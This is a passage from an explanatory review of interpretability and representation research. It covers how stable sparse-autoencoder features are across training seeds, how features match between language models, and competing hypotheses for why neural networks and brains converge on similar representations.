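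In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data reduced this last, unstable group to about 8% of features.

The unstable features were less important. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature, but removing stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

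Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activity space in every run. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, just as the invented rotated animal represented the same triangle with different tuning curves. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. The autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though other causes may contribute in real models.

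The result also depended on the autoencoder's design. On the same GPT-2 layer, an older type that penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features (k) had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions explained only 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A statement such as "half of the features are reproducible" therefore describes both the model and the autoencoder.

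Stability is still informative about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations of the features scored well. A convincing label is therefore not good evidence that a feature will reappear. Researchers can often identify the reliable features without training many autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a score based on six statistics from a single run would rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

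### Features in separately trained models

A feature can be reproducible in one model and still be specific to that model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, changing only the seed within each pair. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 features, and 7,600 of these each closely tracked a single neuron of the model.

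Neurons give the transcoder fixed directions to find, which helps explain why those features recur. But Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons have a counterpart in a copy of the model trained from a different seed. If this also holds for newer models, many of the features a transcoder finds most reliably may not exist in the same form in another copy. Retraining the transcoder on the same model would not reveal this, because both runs would be tracking the same neurons.

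Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that larger dictionaries will reveal many more shared features. When they increased the width to about a million features, the number shared between seeds rose only to 22,000. Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to recover a growing number of stable features, and in their data the number of matches grew fivefold when the dictionary grew eightfold. The studies used different models and tools, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used a stricter test that required both the input and output directions of a feature to match. Their training method may also have lowered the count, since many of the unmatched features in their transcoders had stayed close to their random starting weights.

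To find out whether two models share features, researchers have to train a tool on each that extracts a dictionary of features, then compare the dictionaries. Peng and colleagues did this for the Gemini model and Nemotron, an embedding model from Nvidia. The two models represent text as lists of numbers of different lengths, so the researchers could not compare the features' directions and instead correlated their activity over about 89 million texts. Of the roughly 131,000 features in each dictionary, 11,000 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other model, and 27,000 had a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

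These matches make up about 8% of one dictionary and 21% of the other. These are minimum figures because the search did not check every possible pair. Neither dictionary had a second seed at this size, so it is unclear how many of the missing matches are due to the autoencoders. The comparison is good evidence that two separately built models can share thousands of quite specific features, but it doesn't establish how many they don't share. Anyone who wants to carry a label from one model to the other can use the correlation to test each feature directly.

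### A rotation between models

Copies of a model trained from different seeds have residual streams with the same number of dimensions, so researchers can compare them by direction. But researchers have little reason to expect the axes to match, because no activation function acts on each entry of the residual stream separately, as it does on single neurons. In principle, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

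*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposed that copies with different seeds differ mainly by such a rotation. The evidence comes from two small cases: a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks whether brackets are properly nested, and nine copies of Pythia with about 70 million parameters each.

An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia failed on the others. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than simply predicting the average activity every time. McCann then fitted the rotation R that brings the activity of one copy as close as possible to that of another on the same text:

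minimise ‖A₂R − A₁‖.

Here each row of A₁ and A₂ is one copy's activity at one token, and R can rotate or reflect the activity but not stretch it. After this rotation, the original autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the other copies.

Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the bracket model, McCann also tested the autoencoder on random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activity. The noise contains no features, but the autoencoder still explained 94 to 98% of its variance. A rotation could therefore restore much of the reconstruction just by lining up the directions of greatest variance.

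A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both copies. Before the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies of Pythia was at most 0.08. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers something the copies share, but most features still respond quite differently. McCann acknowledges that part of the difference is not a rotation. A general linear mapping might recover more of what the copies share, as it did for some of the vision networks and brains discussed earlier.

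McCann also found that the fitted rotations look completely random. For any rotation of a d-dimensional space,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where I is the rotation that changes nothing and tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance ‖R − I‖ should be about 32. The measured average was 31.99. This is good evidence that the axes of one copy are no guide to those of another. But the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activity would look random as well, so the result does not show that the copies are otherwise the same.

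One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When each copy of Pythia had its own autoencoder, the feature directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9 at intermediate layers. If the axes of two copies are unrelated, the same feature should point in unrelated directions. The autoencoders may have all started from the same random weights, and training may have left many directions almost unchanged, as Shabalin and Piotrowski observed in some transcoders. The high cosine would then reflect the autoencoders' shared initial weights. Consistent with this, McCann concludes that matching directions alone are not enough to establish that two models share features.

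Interventions developed on one copy also need care when applied to another. McCann took directions that separate, for example, positive from negative sentences in one copy and added them unchanged to the activity of other copies. The directions disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's.

A researcher who has labelled the features of one copy of a model could use a rotation to find candidate counterparts in another copy, then check on ordinary text whether each candidate responds to the same things as the original feature. In Pythia, 15 to 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5 after the rotation, depending on the layer, compared with at most 8% before it.

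## Competing explanations of why representations converge

Models that differ only in their random seed share an architecture and training data, so their representations should be somewhat similar. It is harder to explain why networks with different architectures also represent inputs in somewhat similar ways, even when one learned from images and the other from text. Researchers have proposed three explanations, each with different implications for what differences between individuals mean.

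### One model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of the world. It compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are different projections of the same events, and a good enough model recovers those events.

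Huh and colleagues define a representation by its similarity structure. They compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images the vision model placed closest to it and the ten other captions the language model placed closest to its caption, then calculated the share of neighbours common to both lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the average overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

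"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, which is the contravariance principle. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution if one exists. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to give similar lists of numbers to observations that tend to occur close together in time. For observations a and b, its best solution is

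f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where f(a) is the network's list for a, P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 2% of moments and appear together in 1%, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.0004 = 25. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same table of similarities. Something like this happens with colours. The similarities between colours that networks learn from text roughly match human perception, as do those calculated from images.

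This account suggests that individuals differ mostly because they fall short of a shared representation. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks had more similar representations. But the proof fails when inputs carry different information, and no caption conveys everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which two models' representations converge only as far as their inputs share information and their capacity allows. They also accept that specialised systems might not converge.

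More data does not always make representations converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear network that compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but can change the distances between compressed inputs. The task does not favour one V over another, so the distances depend on the random starting weights. Even in the limit of unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of training runs produced closely matching distances, although every network had learned to reconstruct its inputs about as well as possible.

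A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that a preference for simple solutions can make networks converge even when the data alone don't determine the solution. When Shi and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to their linear networks, training runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Many practical networks use such a penalty, although they are not linear.

Some critics accept that representations are similar but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge on the reality in the hypothesis, because that reality is not a representation. The formula above partly answers this objection, because it defines a specific table of similarities on which networks could converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations cannot settle what a representation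 is about. If both horses and distant cows activate a unit, the unit could represent horses, or it could represent anything that is a horse or a cow. Two networks could still share a similarity structure even if this question about meaning is unresolved.

### Correcting for the size of a network

Large networks can appear more alike simply because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. One is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated layers on n inputs, and the layers have d₁ and d₂ independent units, each with a variance of 1. The true covariances between the layers are all zero, but in a sample the expected sum of their squares is

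d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

The chance level of centred kernel alignment therefore grows roughly in proportion to d/n. In the comparisons between vision and language models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers, so the best match is higher by chance alone. The correction deals with width and depth together:

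1. Compare all pairs of layers on the matched images and captions, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer. Find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The results show how high networks of this width and depth score by chance, including the advantage of choosing the best layers.
4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, and find the threshold c that at most 5% of them exceed.
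5. Calculate the corrected score, (s − c) / (1 − c), and replace any negative result with zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. Their corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the apparent benefit of size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on Procrustes analysis, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs but not on width. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

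These results led to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic claim, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. It leaves more room for individual differences, since two equally capable networks could share neighbourhoods but arrange them differently overall. Two rats with different grid spacings may be an example. If several modules together identify each position, the positions with the most similar activity should be the closest in both rats. The similarity of more distant positions would depend on each rat's spacings.

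However, the correction may also remove real convergence. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, which had only three sizes, the correction changed the rank correlation between model size and centred kernel alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

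The trends they report are also fragile. In one family, normalising the activity differently turned strongly positive trends into strongly negative ones, for both centred kernel alignment and neighbour overlap. A trend with model size is therefore weak evidence for either hypothesis unless it holds under several reasonable ways of processing the data.

### What exactly converges

Even the local agreement may be coarser than it seems. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two models of the same kind was far more stable. In a large collection, a vision model might match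 a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with another caption about the same model of car. When the researchers instead counted the closest 1% as neighbours, the overlap did not depend on the size of the collection.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this disagreement. Longer captions brought vision and language models closer together, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words. Two language models had closely matching fine structure, as did two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

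Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. But the fall also depended on what the models had in common. In their own experiment, each doubling of the collection typically reduced the overlap between a vision model and a language model by about a third, whereas chance overlap would halve. The reduction was about 14% between two vision models and less than 1% between copies of Pythia with different seeds. The experiment included only four pairs of Pythia models, but it suggests that networks with more in common agree on finer details.

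In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues questioned the contrast between local and global convergence. They pointed out that neighbour overlap compares which items are related, while the usual global measures compare distances. They designed a global measure that compares links between items instead. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links, then it counts how many links two models share. After the correction for network size, this overlap was above chance in all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with the models' capacity.

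You and colleagues then added distances by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. The scores must fall as τ shrinks, but the trend with capacity also became flatter. The same happened when they applied the weights to nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, and much less on exact distances.

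There is limited evidence that this agreement is global. Shi and colleagues showed in October that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the local one. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in more than 90% of pairs, but they had no established trend with model size.

### Overlapping conditions

The third explanation is that systems have similar representations because they share conditions. An animal's Umwelt, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the world as that animal senses it and acts on it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but it cannot see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, data and objective. They propose that two systems represent the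 world alike to the extent that these conditions overlap. Where the conditions differ, each system may have the representation that suits it best, so a difference between two representations does not necessarily mean that either is deficient.

They cite systematic differences as support. Learning to read, or long experience with Pokémon or cars, can produce a new specialised region in a person's brain. Most vision networks with standard training rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape.

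Bosch and colleagues also suggest that networks resemble human brains because people took the photographs in the training data, named the categories and borrowed ideas from the brain when designing architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences may have contributed to convergence. A better test would include networks trained on very different input, such as smells or the echoes that bats use, to see where the similarity ends.

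The weakest step in the argument is the inference that systematic differences are adaptive. The presence or absence of ocular dominance columns in squirrel monkeys has no known effect on their sight, and there is no evidence that chance differences in flies' visual wiring suit each fly's circumstances. Bosch and colleagues set aside unsystematic differences between individual animals, yet they list random starting weights among the sources of systematic differences between networks, even though a network cannot adapt to its starting weights. The hypothesis does correctly predict that networks that differ only in their starting weights should be more alike than networks trained on different data.

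Bosch and colleagues also argue against a stronger claim than the one Huh and colleagues make. The Platonic hypothesis makes exceptions for systems that receive different information and have different needs, so it does not require the brains of a bee and a person to converge. But these exceptions limit what it can predict about animals, because every animal has limited senses and particular needs.

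The Umwelt hypothesis has the opposite problem. It could fit almost any result, because a researcher who finds that two systems are alike can usually identify some condition they share. The hypothesis becomes testable when the researcher sets the overlap between the systems' conditions in advance. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial languages. Each sentence started as one abstract symbol, which split into more concrete symbols over four levels, the last of which produced words. Two languages shared the rules for the upper levels but had different rules and words at the lower ones.

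A transformer's activity for a sentence and its translation was more similar when the two languages shared more levels. This held even for separate transformers that had each learned only one language. Similarity peaked in the middle layers, which carry more of the shared abstract content. Early layers process the words of one language, and late layers prepare the next word.

Doshi and colleagues also worked out the best possible way to predict the next word in these languages. It keeps some information specific to each language because it must eventually choose a word. Two perfect models can therefore differ, as the Umwelt hypothesis holds, but they share the hidden structure that produced both sentences, as the Platonic hypothesis holds. The experiment supports both ideas, though it varied only the data and did not test the effects of different bodies, goals or learning rules.

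### From animals to training runs

Animals resemble each other for different reasons than networks do, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. The table compares animals of one species with two groups of networks.

| | Animals of one species | Copies with different seeds | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Similar genes and development | Identical architecture | Often related architectures |
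| Starting connections | Partly set by genes | Random | Random |
| Experience or data | Different for each animal | Usually identical | Often overlapping |
| Number of neurons or units | Varies | Identical | Varies |
| Physical limits on the code | Energy, wiring and noise | Few | Few |

Genes and development give animals a common starting point that networks lack. Every blowfly has H1 neurons, and ferrets raised in the dark still form orientation maps. When all members of a species share a cell type or a brain area, they may have inherited it, and inheritance gives no reason to expect a counterpart in every network.

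Physical limits also restrict the codes that brains can use, which may help explain why rats have hexagonal grid cells when most networks trained to track position do not. Bosch and colleagues note that most networks lack such limits. Animals of one species also have similar bodies, so two monkeys must solve much the same problem to move an arm. These factors should make animals' neural codes more alike than those of networks that share only a task.

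Differences in experience, and usually in genes, make animals less alike. Thobani and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two, and evidence that the number of distinct brain areas can also vary. Small, noisy recordings can make animals appear less alike than they are. Networks, by contrast, can be more alike than their task requires, because gradient training favours a narrow range of solutions.

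Changing a network's seed reproduces only a small part of the variation between brains. The simulated animals in the study by Thobani and colleagues differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. These differences resemble chance variation in early development, and perhaps in the order in which animals meet the same experiences, but they leave out differences in genes, brain size and what the animals experience. A mapping that works between seeds may therefore be too strict for real brains, so it makes sense to identify the mapping separately in each species, as the study did for mice and people. Networks with different numbers of units and partly different training data would more realistically represent a population of animals.

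Models from different developers vary in size and design, so they are more like separate species than individuals of one species. But they often learn from overlapping internet text, while two species may have much less experience in common. A feature that recurs in several commercial language models may therefore reflect the text they share.

Differences between animals are usually a better guide to networks than similarities are. If flies with the same developmental programme still differ in which Kenyon cells respond to an odour, we have little reason to expect two networks with random starting weights to assign a feature to the same unit. Indeed, few individual units recurred across copies of GPT-2. But this inference can fail when training narrows the range of possible solutions, as it did for the networks trained on the rats' decision task.

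A similarity between animals is more likely to extend to networks if it also appears where inheritance cannot explain it. For example, cats and image-recognition networks both have edge detectors, although they share no genes or developmental programme.
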